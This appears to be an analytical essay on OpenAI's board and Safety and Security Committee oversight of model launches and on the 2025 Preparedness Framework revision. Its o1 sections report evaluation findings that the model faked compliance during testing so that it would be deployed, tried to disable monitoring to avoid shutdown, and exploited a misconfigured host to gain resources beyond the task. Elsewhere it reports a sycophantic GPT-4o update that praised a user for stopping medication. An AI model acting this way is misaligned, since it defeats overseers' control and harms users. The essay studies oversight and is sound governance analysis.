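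On 22 July, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024), led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, sent Altman twelve questions about safety and employment practices, citing the Post's report. They asked whether independent experts could test OpenAI's systems before release, and whether OpenAI would involve such experts in its governance, such as on the Safety and Security Committee that its board had formed two weeks after the launch. They did not ask whether the directors had seen GPT-4o's results, although the beta framework had given outsiders a basis for asking precisely that. According to Council's *OpenAI Reaffirms Commitment to AI Safety Following New Lawmaker Concerns*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied with a letter about the company's mission and its rigorous safety standards.

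### The days available

OpenAI has not published the dates of the final tests. If the team worked until the day before the launch, the tests began on Saturday 4 May by Fortune's count of nine days, or on Monday 6 May by the Post's count of a week. The last column of the timeline below is inferred from the framework's rules and assumes everyone followed them promptly.

| Date in 2024 | Event | The most that directors could have had |
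|---|---|---|
| April | The Preparedness team warns leaders that time will be short | A monthly report, perhaps with ratings for an earlier version |
| 4 to 6 May | The final tests begin | No results for the launch version |
| Friday 10 May | Last working day before the launch | Partial results |
| Monday 13 May | OpenAI launches GPT-4o with text output only | A preliminary assessment and SAG's recommendation |
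| Mid-June | Outside red teamers are still testing the voice features | At least one monthly report issued since the launch |
| 8 August | OpenAI publishes the system card | The full ratings, now public |

The monthly report would probably have come too early or too late. The framework did not set a day for it. If the Preparedness team sent it on the first of each month, the May report went out before the final tests began and the June report arrived 19 days after the launch. With a report on the fifteenth, the directors would have read about the launch version two days after its release. If every day of the month was equally likely, the chance that a report fell within the seven to nine days of testing was between 23% and 30%, and even then it could have included only partial results.

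The remaining possibility is a case from SAG, which its chair could send at any time. Suppose the tests finished on Friday 10 May, SAG studied the results on Saturday, and its chair sent a recommendation to Leadership and the board that evening. The directors would have Sunday to read it, question the testers, meet and vote. This is feasible, since Delaware law generally lets directors meet by telephone. But a single late result would use up all the spare time, and if the tests ran through Sunday there would be none. The directors could then only have ordered the launch postponed until they had read the findings.

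The directors would also have needed a reason to reverse the decision. By that Sunday, SAG had rated the model fit for release and the safety team thought it was safe. The one obvious objection was that nobody had finished checking the results. A cautious director could have proposed the fallback of holding Monday's event with the earlier version of GPT-4o, which would have been much less disruptive than cancelling the launch. But Murati and the other leaders had agreed to use the fallback only if the tests found something alarming, and the tests had not.

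The directors had a better opportunity in April, when the Preparedness team already knew that the schedule was tight. Had the board known too, it could have told Leadership to move the date or to leave five clear days between the results and the launch, even without any findings about the model. However, OpenAI had not promised to include launch schedules in the monthly report. The directors could demand further information, but they would first have had to suspect a problem. Unhappy employees could have alerted them, though those who spoke to the Post asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation.

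### Stopping a launch and withdrawing a model

The directors could still have used their reversal right after 13 May. People used GPT-4o through OpenAI's own services, so the board could have ordered the company to switch it off the next day or the next month. OpenAI showed in April 2025 that this was practical. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company quickly withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively and went back to a version from the previous November. Withdrawing the update could not undo the conversations people had already had with it. Users reported that ChatGPT had praised one person's decision to stop taking medication, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

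The harm from delaying a reversal depends on the type of risk. A model that is too persuasive does most of its harm gradually, over many conversations, so withdrawing it after a month would still prevent much of the harm. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon might need only one conversation to do so, and withdrawing it the next day could be useless. GPT-4o's only doubtful rating was for persuasion, so a late reversal would have been more useful here than for most of the risks in the framework.

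The directors also know more after a launch. By the summer of 2024 they could have had METR's and Apollo's results as well as the disputed persuasion finding. But they would probably have wanted stronger evidence before acting than they would have needed before the launch. On 12 May, a researcher's suspicion that the model was "high" might have justified a week's delay. A month later, acting on the same suspicion would have meant withdrawing a product that people and businesses were using, while OpenAI's own experts argued that the test was flawed. By October OpenAI was citing use by "hundreds of millions of people" as evidence that its risk assessment had been right.

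The directors had longer to object to the voice features. OpenAI launched GPT-4o with text output only, so its testers could keep working on speech for weeks after 13 May. One of the persuasion studies for voice involved more than 3,800 people and a second survey a week after the first. Testers could hardly have completed and analysed a study like that in the final week of tests in May. Releasing a model in stages gives a board something close to the waiting period that the beta framework lacked, at least for the later stages.

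OpenAI accepted that the schedule had been too tight. The Preparedness team's representative told the Post that the company was "rethinking our whole way of doing it", and on 21 May OpenAI promised more time for safety testing before major launches. It did not promise to set aside time for the directors between the end of testing and launch.

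## The Safety and Security Committee and the release of o1 in 2024

On 28 May 2024, fifteen days after the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI's directors formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to examine safety decisions for the full board. At first the committee could only give advice. On 16 September, four days after releasing its next major model, o1, OpenAI announced that the committee had the power to delay a launch.

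### The first committee

OpenAI chose four directors to lead the committee: Bret Taylor, as chair; Adam D'Angelo; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Sam Altman. Five senior employees joined them, including Aleksander Madry, the head of Preparedness, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI forms safety and security committee to oversee AI projects* (2024) lists these nine original members, six of whom worked for OpenAI. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, became the tenth member when he joined the board in June.

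The committee's job was to make recommendations to the full board on "critical safety and security decisions". Altman therefore decided on releases as chief executive, advised the board on those decisions as a committee member, and helped the board consider that advice as a director. Madry was in a similar position because his team ran the tests that the committee would discuss.

Having insiders on the committee had some advantages. Madry would have known at once that his team had only a week to test a model, while an outside director might have learned this only from press reports. Insiders could also help with the committee's first task, a general review of OpenAI's procedures, because they ran those procedures.

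The timing made Altman's membership look worse. Morris (2024) noted in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, less than ten days before announcing the committee. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left, and Leike had accused OpenAI of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". Morris expected Altman's oversight of the committee to attract scrutiny.

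### The 90-day review

OpenAI gave the committee 90 days to evaluate and develop the company's safeguards, with help from outside advisers such as Rob Joyce and John Carlin, both former cybersecurity officials. The full board would then consider the recommendations, and OpenAI would publish an update on those it adopted.

The 90 days ended on 26 August, and OpenAI published the results three weeks later. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists five areas where the company was adopting the committee's recommendations. Three of them concern the board only indirectly. OpenAI promised tighter internal separation of information and more round-the-clock security staff. It also said it would "look for more ways to share and explain" its safety work and explore more independent testing, building on recent agreements with the American and British AI Safety Institutes.

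The fourth area was governance. The SSC became "an independent Board oversight committee" under Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed on, while Altman, Taylor and the five employees left. OpenAI did not mention the departures. Morris (2024) wrote in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* that Altman's removal was "seemingly" a response to concerns about conflicts of interest. Kolter had joined OpenAI's board in August, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Safety and Security Measures with Independent Oversight*, so he could have taken part only in the last weeks of the review.

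Delaware's corporate code may also have been a reason to remove the employees, because it allows only directors to sit on a committee that exercises the board's own powers. A panel with five employees on it could advise the board but probably could not delay a launch on the board's behalf.

The fifth recommendation was for an "integrated safety and security framework" with clear criteria for launching a model, which the SSC would have to approve. This gave the committee a power of approval, but over the criteria and not over each launch. Once it had agreed to the criteria, Leadership could apply them to a model and release it without a vote by the committee. (In the April 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gave the committee oversight of Leadership's decisions.)

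### The power to delay a launch

Under the September arrangements, the company's leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for "major model releases". The committee, "along with the full board", would oversee launches and have "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". OpenAI did not define a major release or say how long before a launch the briefing had to take place.

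The phrase "along with the full board" could mean that the committee and the board can each order a delay, or that the committee needs the board's agreement. On the first reading, three of the committee's four members could stop a launch. On the second, they would also need a majority of the larger board, which included Altman. Morris reported that the committee could delay a release, while Euronews (2024) reported that the board could. The first reading seems more likely because OpenAI later attributed the power to the committee alone, but even then the full board could presumably overrule the committee.

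The delay authority overlaps with the board's older right to reverse decisions, as the table shows.

| | Reversal right | Delay authority |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Beta framework, December 2023 | OpenAI's announcement, September 2024 |
| Holder | The board | The SSC, "along with the full board" |
| Timing | Once Leadership has decided, before or after a launch | Before a launch |
| Scope | Any decision under the framework, including those on training, ratings and safeguards | Releases of models |
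| Possible orders | The opposite decision or a different course of action | A postponement until safety concerns are addressed |
| If the directors do nothing | Leadership's decision stands | The launch goes ahead |

In both cases, doing nothing allows OpenAI to release the model. The launch would presumably also go ahead if the committee's four members split evenly on whether to delay it.

The delay authority is similar to the veto some journalists thought the board had received in 2023, but it is temporary. OpenAI did not specify who decides when a safety concern has been addressed. The committee could hold a model back indefinitely if it makes that decision, while a delay might last only a day if Leadership does.

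The committee's new power to postpone a release probably added little legally, because a board that can reverse a release decision can also postpone the release. It may have mattered more in practice, because four directors with a specific brief can meet more easily than a full board, and asking for another two weeks of tests is a much milder step than overruling the chief executive. The committee also doesn't have to wait for Leadership to decide. In April 2024, a committee with this power could have postponed GPT-4o without contradicting a decision to release it.

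The authority to delay a release is of no use once a model has launched. OpenAI promised the committee and the board regular reports on how models behaved after release. If a report showed serious misuse, the directors would need their right to reverse decisions to have the model withdrawn.

OpenAI still did not set a minimum period between the directors' briefing and the launch, so it could brief the committee the day before a launch without breaking any promise. heise's *OpenAI founds independent body* reported that the committee would have 90 days to act, but this was a mistake, apparently a confusion with the length of the review.

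### What the directors reviewed before o1

The o1 models work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. The committee's published role was still to make recommendations, so the release did not quite test the authority to delay releases, although the full board could have reversed it.

OpenAI disclosed on 16 September that the committee had reviewed the criteria for judging whether o1 was fit to launch and the results of its safety evaluations. The full board had also reviewed the safety assessment. OpenAI has disclosed considerably less about the directors' part in the release of GPT-4o. The committee's review of the criteria was useful because directors who see only that a model passed cannot tell how demanding the test was.

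OpenAI did not date either review. The best evidence that they took place before the launch is a launch-day article on the gadget site Geeky Gadgets, which reported that the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the committee and the board had all reviewed the models' risks and safeguards. The site is not a strong source, but it published this four days before OpenAI's announcement and probably took it from the company's launch material. heise also understood the review to have come before the launch. It probably did, but nobody has reported how long the directors had to consider the findings.

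The testing dates suggest that the directors had little time to consider the results before the launch. OpenAI published the o1 system card on launch day, whereas it published GPT-4o's card 87 days after that model's launch. According to the o1 card (OpenAI, 2024), the research nonprofit METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August and a later one on 3 September, and tested them until 9 September. The directors could therefore have had METR's complete results for three days at most.

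SAG rated both models "medium" overall and for two categories, persuasion and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It rated them "low" for cybersecurity and autonomy. Euronews attributed the "medium" rating to the committee. The o1 models scored higher on weapons than GPT-4o, which had been rated "low", because they could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, though OpenAI judged that they could not enable non-experts to make one. The beta framework allowed OpenAI to release a "medium" model, so the directors could not object that the release broke the rules.

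They did have reason to ask questions. METR found that the o1 models performed no better on its autonomy tasks than the best public model. But small changes to the software around the models had improved their results substantially, and many of their failures looked fixable, so METR could not confidently put an upper limit on their abilities. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their overseers, gave o1-preview a goal that conflicted with its developers' goal. In some runs, the model did what the developers wanted during testing so that they would deploy it, and planned to pursue the goal Apollo had given it afterwards. Apollo believed that o1-preview could not cause a catastrophe this way, but its tests could not definitively rule that out.

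In one of OpenAI's hacking exercises, a version of o1-preview without safeguards was supposed to break into a computer that had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control system on the machine running the exercise, and used it to start a new copy of the target that revealed the answer. OpenAI called the behaviour benign, but also an example of a model gathering more resources when its goal proved impossible.

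A delay of just two weeks might have let METR narrow its estimate of what the model could do, without any director having to declare the model unsafe. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, complained in *OpenAI's Latest Threats Make a Mockery of Its Claims to Openness* that neither outside evaluator could offer firm assurances, partly for lack of time and access. The complaint seems fair for METR, which had the later version of o1-preview for less than a week. It is weaker for Apollo, whose caveat was about what its tests could measure.

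The directors may also have seen results for a slightly weaker model than the one the public received. Most of the published scores came from a near-final version of o1-preview, which solved 26.7% of high-school-level hacking challenges and 2.5% of professional ones. The final version solved 43% and 7.3%. OpenAI still judged the risk "low", and the professional score supports that, but the increase is large for what OpenAI called "slight further improvements".

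Fortune later reported that Altman pushed past internal objections to release o1. The public record does not show whether the committee heard about them. OpenAI's account of the ratings in the system card mentions SAG but neither the committee nor the board, and the company has not published minutes or questions from the directors' review.

On 5 December OpenAI released the full version of o1, which SAG gave the same ratings as the first two. Apollo's findings were more worrying this time. When o1 believed that its developers were monitoring it and would shut it down for pursuing its goal, it tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of runs. Apollo again thought catastrophic results were unlikely because o1 was not yet good enough at acting on its own.

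Two weeks after the release, OpenAI (2024) added a section to the December system card explaining that it had run the Preparedness tests on a near-final version of o1. It argued that the results still applied, because later training had mainly improved how the model formatted its answers and followed instructions. Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, had already complained that OpenAI was not testing the model it released. He asked the company on 11 December which results described the full o1, and two days later he had no substantive reply. On 17 December OpenAI launched an improved o1, which the card does not cover.

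These updates show a weakness in the promise to brief the committee on "major model releases". A company that improves its models every few weeks has to decide which changes are major, and OpenAI left that decision to the people who would give the briefings.

### The February 2025 update

OpenAI described both bodies again in February 2025, in a progress report on its voluntary commitments prepared for an AI summit in Paris. OpenAI wrote that SAG evaluates risk levels, thresholds and safeguards and makes recommendations to leadership, and that the SSC "performs oversight of major model releases" and can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. This description of the SSC omitted the earlier phrase "along with the full board".

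The beta framework was still in force while OpenAI worked on a revision. The framework gave the committee no role because OpenAI had written it five months before the committee existed. Committee members would have received SAG's cases and the monthly reports as directors, but the framework did not require anyone to put a case before the committee first, or specify what should happen if the committee and the full board disagreed.

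For about seven months, until the April 2025 revision, the framework therefore let the directors reverse any decision and the September announcement let them delay a launch, but neither document explained how the two powers fitted together. OpenAI's governance summary in the February update mentioned the delay authority but not the reversal right, so anyone who read only the update would have concluded that the directors could only postpone a launch.

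### Doubts about the committee's independence

heise questioned how a committee made up entirely of OpenAI directors could be independent. It drew a contrast with Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed content on Facebook and Instagram and whose members hold no other position at Meta.

The answer depends on whom the committee is supposed to be independent of. In corporate governance, an independent committee is usually one without executives, and by that standard the SSC qualified once Altman and the five employees had left. Outsiders would have been more detached from OpenAI, but they could not have exercised the board's legal powers or owed a director's duties to the nonprofit. Their authority would have rested on a promise by the company to obey them. For the specific job of stopping a launch, directors are probably the better choice. (OpenAI made commitments about the committee's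 role to state attorneys general in October 2025.)

But the committee was not independent of the full board, which shared its authority to delay releases. Altman still sat on the board and was already a member when Nakasone and Kolter joined. This does not mean that either owed him anything, and he had only one vote. D'Angelo had sat on the board that fired Altman in 2023, so at least one committee member had already been through a serious conflict with the chief executive.

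The other doubt concerns information, and I think it is the more serious one.

The committee would get its briefings from "company leadership", the same people whose releases it might want to delay. Removing employees from the committee had made this problem worse, because the first committee, despite its conflict of interest, had included the head of Preparedness.

OpenAI replies that the committee would have other sources of information. It promised the members regular reports on technical assessments and "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams, and the beta framework already entitled the directors to the Preparedness team's monthly report. Kolter, a machine learning professor, could also read test results critically without a summary from management. These safeguards help, but they work less well when staff disagree with their own leaders, as some reportedly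 did over o1. OpenAI did not specify who would choose the teams' representatives or whether the directors could question them without Leadership present.

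## The April 2025 revision: what moved to the committee and what stayed with the board

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the beta framework with a second version. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) took over reviewing Leadership's decisions, but the board kept the power to reverse them. OpenAI also dropped most of the clauses that required its staff to keep the board informed.

Appendix B, which is about a page long, sets out who makes decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still referred readers to it in May 2026. Three months later, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the whole framework (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

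### The two versions compared

The table compares the clauses that matter for the board's role in OpenAI's beta framework and in the 2025 revision.

| Subject | Beta framework, December 2023 | 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing processes, reviewing decisions, requiring information | The board | The SSC |
| Reversing a decision or ordering a different course | The board | "The Board" |
| Routine reports | A monthly report to SAG, Leadership and the board | Reports to SAG on each covered deployment |
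| SAG's recommendations | To Leadership, with a copy to the board | To Leadership |
| Documents the directors need not ask for | "Appropriate documentation" | No clause |
| Internal records | The board and staff can see reports and decisions | OpenAI keeps records; employees can request a summary |
| Appointments to SAG | Leadership appoints, in consultation with the board | Leadership appoints |
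| Outside checks | Audits at intervals SAG sets, or when Leadership or the board requests one | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it |
| Leadership's role | "Default decision-maker on all decisions" | Makes "all final decisions", including "accepting any residual risks" |
| Decisions without SAG | Leadership may make them | Leadership may make them |
| Condition for release | A score of "medium" or below after safeguards | For High capability, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
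| Weaker safeguards at a rival | No clause | OpenAI may adjust its own, on conditions |

The first two rows come from adjacent sentences that OpenAI copied almost word for word from the beta framework. The board was the subject of both sentences in 2023. In the 2025 version, the subject of the first is the SSC, which "will be given visibility into processes", can review decisions and can require reports and information from Leadership. The board is still the subject of the second, and "may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action".

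No other sentence in the revision gives the full board a role. The beta framework also referred four times to the board overruling Leadership, twice in the rules and twice in the hypothetical cases. OpenAI removed all four references, along with the cases, in the revision.

The revision's change log covers none of this. Its governance entry, which begins "Clarify the governance process", describes how SAG oversees the framework and advises Leadership but does not mention the board or the committee. In his review, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on the log because it was incomplete. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), also says that SAG's guidance goes to Leadership "for final decisions" and does not mention the directors. By contrast, OpenAI's website mentioned the reversal right in December 2023.

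The revision did not change the board's right to reverse decisions, so OpenAI could justify leaving it out of the change log. But the revision deleted the directors' rights to information, and "clarify" does not describe that well.

### Who may reverse a decision

Appendix B does not specify whether the SSC can order the withdrawal of a model it concludes Leadership was wrong to release, or whether it has to persuade the full board.

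The wording suggests that the right to reverse decisions stayed with the full board. OpenAI defined "SSC" as the committee and "Board" as its board of directors in the same sentence, then used "Board" in the next. The beta framework had used "BoD", so OpenAI edited the term without changing it to "SSC". The committee may also require information "as necessary to fulfill the Board's oversight role", which suggests that it gathers information on the board's behalf.

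The committee's history supports the same reading. OpenAI created it to advise the full board, and in September 2024 announced that the committee would have the authority to delay a release "along with the full board".

Most of the evidence that the committee can reverse a decision alone comes from other documents. In its February 2025 update, OpenAI attributed the delay authority to the committee alone. The revision's introduction also names only the committee as the overseer of Leadership's decisions. Delaware law lets a board delegate many of its powers to a committee of directors, so the board could have delegated its reversal right by resolution. But Appendix B mentions no such resolution, and authority to delay a launch does not obviously include authority to withdraw a product already in use.

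OpenAI may also have used "the Board" loosely, to cover a committee acting on the board's behalf. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) read the clause this way in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, where they include the reversal sentence in a table of the committee's powers without commenting on the switch from the committee to the board. People do say "the board decided" when they mean one of its committees, but this is the least convincing interpretation because the document had just defined the two terms separately.

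The committee therefore probably had to refer a reversal to the full board, unless the directors had delegated the power elsewhere. This could decide a close case. Suppose the board has ten members, including the committee's four and the chief executive, and all four committee members want to withdraw a model. If the committee can act alone, it has enough votes to do so. If the full board has to decide and everyone attends, a majority is six, so the committee needs two more votes from the other six directors. Those six are the chief executive, whose decision they would be reversing, and five directors who have no right under the revision to see the evidence that persuaded the committee.

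Before a launch, the committee might not need to reverse a decision, because delaying the launch would be enough. But OpenAI did not write the authority to delay into the revision. The September 2024 announcement presumably still applied, so the committee's strongest power was set out in a blog post and not in the rules that staff were supposed to follow.

The committee was also supposed to approve OpenAI's new launch criteria. If those are the criteria in the 2025 revision, the text does not record the committee's approval. Under Appendix B, SAG reviews any proposed change to the framework and sends Leadership a recommendation, as it does in other cases, and the committee has no vote on the change.

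### What OpenAI no longer had to send the directors

OpenAI removed five duties towards the board. The most regular was sending it the monthly report, but the duty to send it a copy of each SAG case probably mattered more, because that was the directors' only advance notice of a decision. SAG must still give Leadership its recommendations, the risks and its reasons, but nobody has to pass them on to the committee or the board.

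The revision also removed a clause whose stated aim was to keep the board "fully informed" by giving directors documents without their having to ask. The committee can still require information, but this power is useful only if its members know there is something to ask about.

The board's right to be consulted on SAG's membership was weak, but losing it still matters because the directors depend on SAG for the closest thing to an independent view inside the company. Since April 2025, the framework has given them no say in who sits on SAG.

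The directors also lost their right to request an outside audit. OpenAI now commits to work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible" if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing. SAG "may opt" to seek an independent expert's opinion. The committee has a general power to require reports, so it could presumably ask Leadership to commission an outside study. Leadership would then choose its own reviewer unless the committee insisted on choosing.

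The revised framework lets any employee request a summary of a model's test results and of SAG's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. OpenAI did not extend this right to directors, who could see the records themselves under the beta framework. On the text alone, an employee therefore has a clearer claim to SAG's recommendation than a director who does not sit on the SSC. A sensible company would still give the director access, and Delaware law lets directors inspect a corporation's records for purposes connected with their role, but directors would need a reason to look.

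If SAG advises against a release and the chief executive goes ahead anyway, the directors should already have SAG's advice under the beta framework. Under the revision, the committee finds out if Leadership mentions the disagreement in a briefing or if a committee member happens to ask for the file. An employee could also raise it, since OpenAI invites staff to report possible violations of the framework or concerns about how the company is carrying it out. But Appendix B lets Leadership reject SAG's advice, so doing so is not a violation, and a worried employee might reasonably conclude that there was nothing to report.

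OpenAI had promised the committee briefings and reports in September 2024 and did not withdraw that promise in April 2025, which partly fills this gap. In practice, a committee member might well have learned more than the beta framework had guaranteed. But OpenAI had promised the full board only "periodic briefings", without saying how often.

### Better reports for the committee to ask for

The revision also introduced two documents that could help a director who did ask, the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report.

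Before a deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations. It sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. Staff compile the results, and anything that affects how to interpret them, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). SAG can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a trial by human experts.

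If the model has crossed a threshold, SAG also needs a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways severe harm could occur and the safeguards against each. It also covers how well those safeguards work, what risk remains and where the evidence is weak. SAG can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

A director would learn much more from these reports than from the old scorecard's one-word ratings, because a Safeguards Report should show how narrow the margin is.

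OpenAI also cleared up a doubt about the beta framework, which never required a case for each launch. SAG now reviews every deployment "in scope", including all frontier models (the company's most advanced) that OpenAI plans to release. The scope also covers significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use, if they substantially advance what AI systems can do, and updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. Each review should produce a written record that the committee can demand.

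The framework's scope still depends on judgements inside OpenAI. Goldman and Kahn (2025) noted in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI had just released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because the company did not consider it a frontier model. SAG makes the final decision on whether the framework applies in unclear cases, so a decision to exclude a model may never reach Leadership or the board.

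### Residual risk and the rival clause

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a company has put its safeguards in place. Under the beta framework, OpenAI measured it by repeating its tests on the model with safeguards. OpenAI called this method "flawed" in the change log but did not explain why. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge even if a determined user can get round the refusals. Examining each safeguard separately should give a more accurate estimate of the risk.

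The new method also replaces a score with a judgement. Before release, a model with High capability must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and SAG assesses whether they do. Leadership then makes the final decision, and Appendix B includes "accepting any residual risks" in that power.

This changes what a sceptical director has to argue. In 2023 a director could point out that a model had scored "high" after safeguards and that the rules therefore barred its release. In 2025 the same director has to show that the safeguards are not good enough, in a dispute with an executive whom the framework authorises to accept the risk that remains. The board can still reverse that acceptance, since it is a decision like any other, but it would have no fixed limit to enforce. (OpenAI kept a stricter rule for models with Critical capability, whose development must stop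 until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.)

If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, Leadership can also decide to adjust the safeguards OpenAI requires of its own models. Before doing so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the rival's release. It must also find that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, but their account omits these important conditions.

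A reasonable argument for the clause is that strict safeguards at OpenAI prevent less harm once anyone can get dangerous help from a rival's model. Mowshowitz accepted this argument and liked that OpenAI would have to acknowledge an adjustment publicly, though he thought it should also have to name the rival. He worried that the company could use the clause as an excuse when the rival's model was considerably weaker than its own.

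This kind of decision benefits from a second opinion, because a company that is losing customers to a less careful rival has an obvious motive to find that the conditions are satisfied. OpenAI promised to inform the public of an adjustment but did not promise to inform the directors first. The directors could reverse the adjustment afterwards, and in this case they would at least have a list of conditions to hold Leadership to.

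OpenAI also narrowed the range of decisions the framework covers. It removed persuasion, saying it would address the problem through its usage policies and misuse investigations. After April 2025, a dispute like the one over GPT-4o's persuasion rating would not have to go to SAG, and the board would have no decision under the framework to reverse. The directors would have to rely on their general authority over the company.

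### Delegation or a weaker supply of information

OpenAI has a good case that it only delegated the board's routine work. When it wrote the beta framework, it had no specialised committee to report to, so it had to inform the whole board. By 2025 it had such a committee, which could meet more often than the board. If every director receives the same monthly report, each may assume that a colleague has read it closely. Many large companies handle their accounts similarly, with an audit committee examining the figures and the full board keeping the final vote.

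OpenAI replaced the board with the committee in one sentence of Appendix B, which mostly leaves directors to ask for what they need. It deleted the duties to send the board reports and SAG's cases and to consult the board on appointments. Delegation doesn't explain these deletions, because OpenAI could have transferred the duties to the committee.

Some of the deletions have an innocent explanation, because the revision contains less procedure in general. The Preparedness team, which had a long list of duties in 2023, does not appear in Appendix B, and OpenAI dropped its plan for yearly safety drills. It also ended the monthly report for SAG and Leadership as well as for the board, because it had moved to reports on individual deployments. Reporting on each deployment is arguably an improvement for a company that releases models every few weeks.

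This accounts for the monthly report but not the copies of SAG's recommendations. OpenAI still set out what SAG must give Leadership for each deployment, and could have added the committee as a second recipient in a few words.

The text therefore better fits the less favourable reading, that the board kept its right to reverse decisions while the framework guaranteed it less of the information needed to use that right. The directors may have noticed no difference, because a chief executive who wants the committee's confidence will send it the reports unprompted, and a diligent chair will ask for them anyway. A written duty to report matters most when relations are poor or Leadership would rather not discuss a result, which is also when a reversal is most likely.

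The full board can reverse a decision, but the revision entitles only the committee to see the evidence. This split is awkward even if the committee gets everything it asks for. The other directors may never hear that there was a question if the committee is satisfied. If the committee is worried, it has to brief them before they can vote, and there may not be time for that before a launch. OpenAI could have avoided this by giving the committee the right to suspend a decision until the full board had met.

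### What critics said about the chief executive's power

Most of the criticism in April 2025 was about other parts of the revision, and none of the critics cited here mentioned the board. The people Goldman and Kahn interviewed or quoted objected mainly to the removal of persuasion and to the clause on rivals. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models, though he was glad overall to see an update. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, took the rival clause as a sign that none of OpenAI's statements on safety were "carved in stone". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might drop risks from their rules just as their models came close to posing them.

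After quoting Appendix B on Leadership's final decisions, Mowshowitz concluded, "It's Sam Altman's call. Full stop." Appendix B does leave the release decision to the chief executive, with or without SAG's advice. But "Full stop" goes too far, as Mowshowitz acknowledged in his next lines when he wrote that the board could "technically" reverse the decision. He put little weight on this power, given how the firing of Altman had turned out, and repeated his call for each of the four parties to have a veto.

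He also argued that Leadership could revise the framework however it wanted, and he was uneasy that OpenAI had changed the rules just before releasing its o3 model. Appendix B largely supports his first point, since Leadership's decision on a change stands unless the board reverses it. The same was true in 2023, but at that time the directors received a copy of the proposal. Under the revision, Leadership could relax a threshold shortly before a launch, and some directors might first learn of the change from OpenAI's website.

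Mowshowitz considered the revision a "trust us" document that committed OpenAI to nothing, and he gave the company credit for being open about that. This is a fair description of the limits on Leadership, since Leadership interprets them and can rewrite them. It is a less accurate description of the board's right to reverse decisions, because the directors would keep their authority under corporate law even if OpenAI deleted Appendix B. The directors depended much more on the framework for their routine supply of information, so the lack of binding commitments does more damage to that supply than to the reversal right.

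Coggins and colleagues reached a similar verdict by a more formal method. They borrowed the idea of affordances, the actions an object makes possible for its users, and classified each clause by how strongly it pushes someone towards an action. The weakest clauses allow an action, stronger ones request it, and only those that demand it can't be ignored. They found that the revision demands no safety measure from anyone. In their analysis, it allows the chief executive to override every safety recommendation and only requests that the SSC hold him to account. They also classified the reversal sentence as a request, in this case for intervention when necessary.

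The paper's claim about overriding recommendations is correct for those made by SAG. Its stronger claim, that the revision allows the chief executive to deploy even more dangerous systems on his own authority, needs qualifying. OpenAI wrote that models with High capability "must" have sufficient safeguards before deployment, so a chief executive who released one without them would be breaking the framework. The likely reply is that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file" and cannot stop him. That is true, but by this standard no company policy would count as a requirement. A more useful objection is that the chief executive makes the final decision, subject to the board, on whether the safeguards are sufficient, so he could release a poorly protected model and maintain that he had followed the rules.

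The paper also treats the revision as encouraging the release of models with "medium" capability, because OpenAI deleted the "low" and "medium" levels. But the beta framework had already allowed Leadership to release such models. Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only the 2025 text. A comparison with the beta framework would have given them better evidence for their argument about accountability, by showing how many of the directors' rights to information OpenAI had removed.

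The paper, from September 2025, relies on outdated information when it says that OpenAI's chief executive "currently co-leads" the SSC and that this compromises the committee's independence. Its source is OpenAI's May 2024 announcement. Altman left the committee in September 2024, as Morris reported at the time, a year before the paper appeared and seven months before the revision it analyses. He kept his seat on the full board. If "the Board" in Appendix B means the full board, as it appears to, Altman was not on the committee that could review his decisions but was on the body that could reverse them, and the revision does not require him to abstain.

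## The October 2025 restructuring and the 2026 framework: which board holds the right

When OpenAI wrote "the Board" into Appendix B in April 2025, it had only one relevant board. The restructuring it completed on 28 October 2025 left it with two. The phrase almost certainly still means the directors of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. But those directors have less direct control over the business than before, and their Safety and Security Committee (SSC) holds the externally enforceable power to stop a release.

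### Two boards with almost the same members

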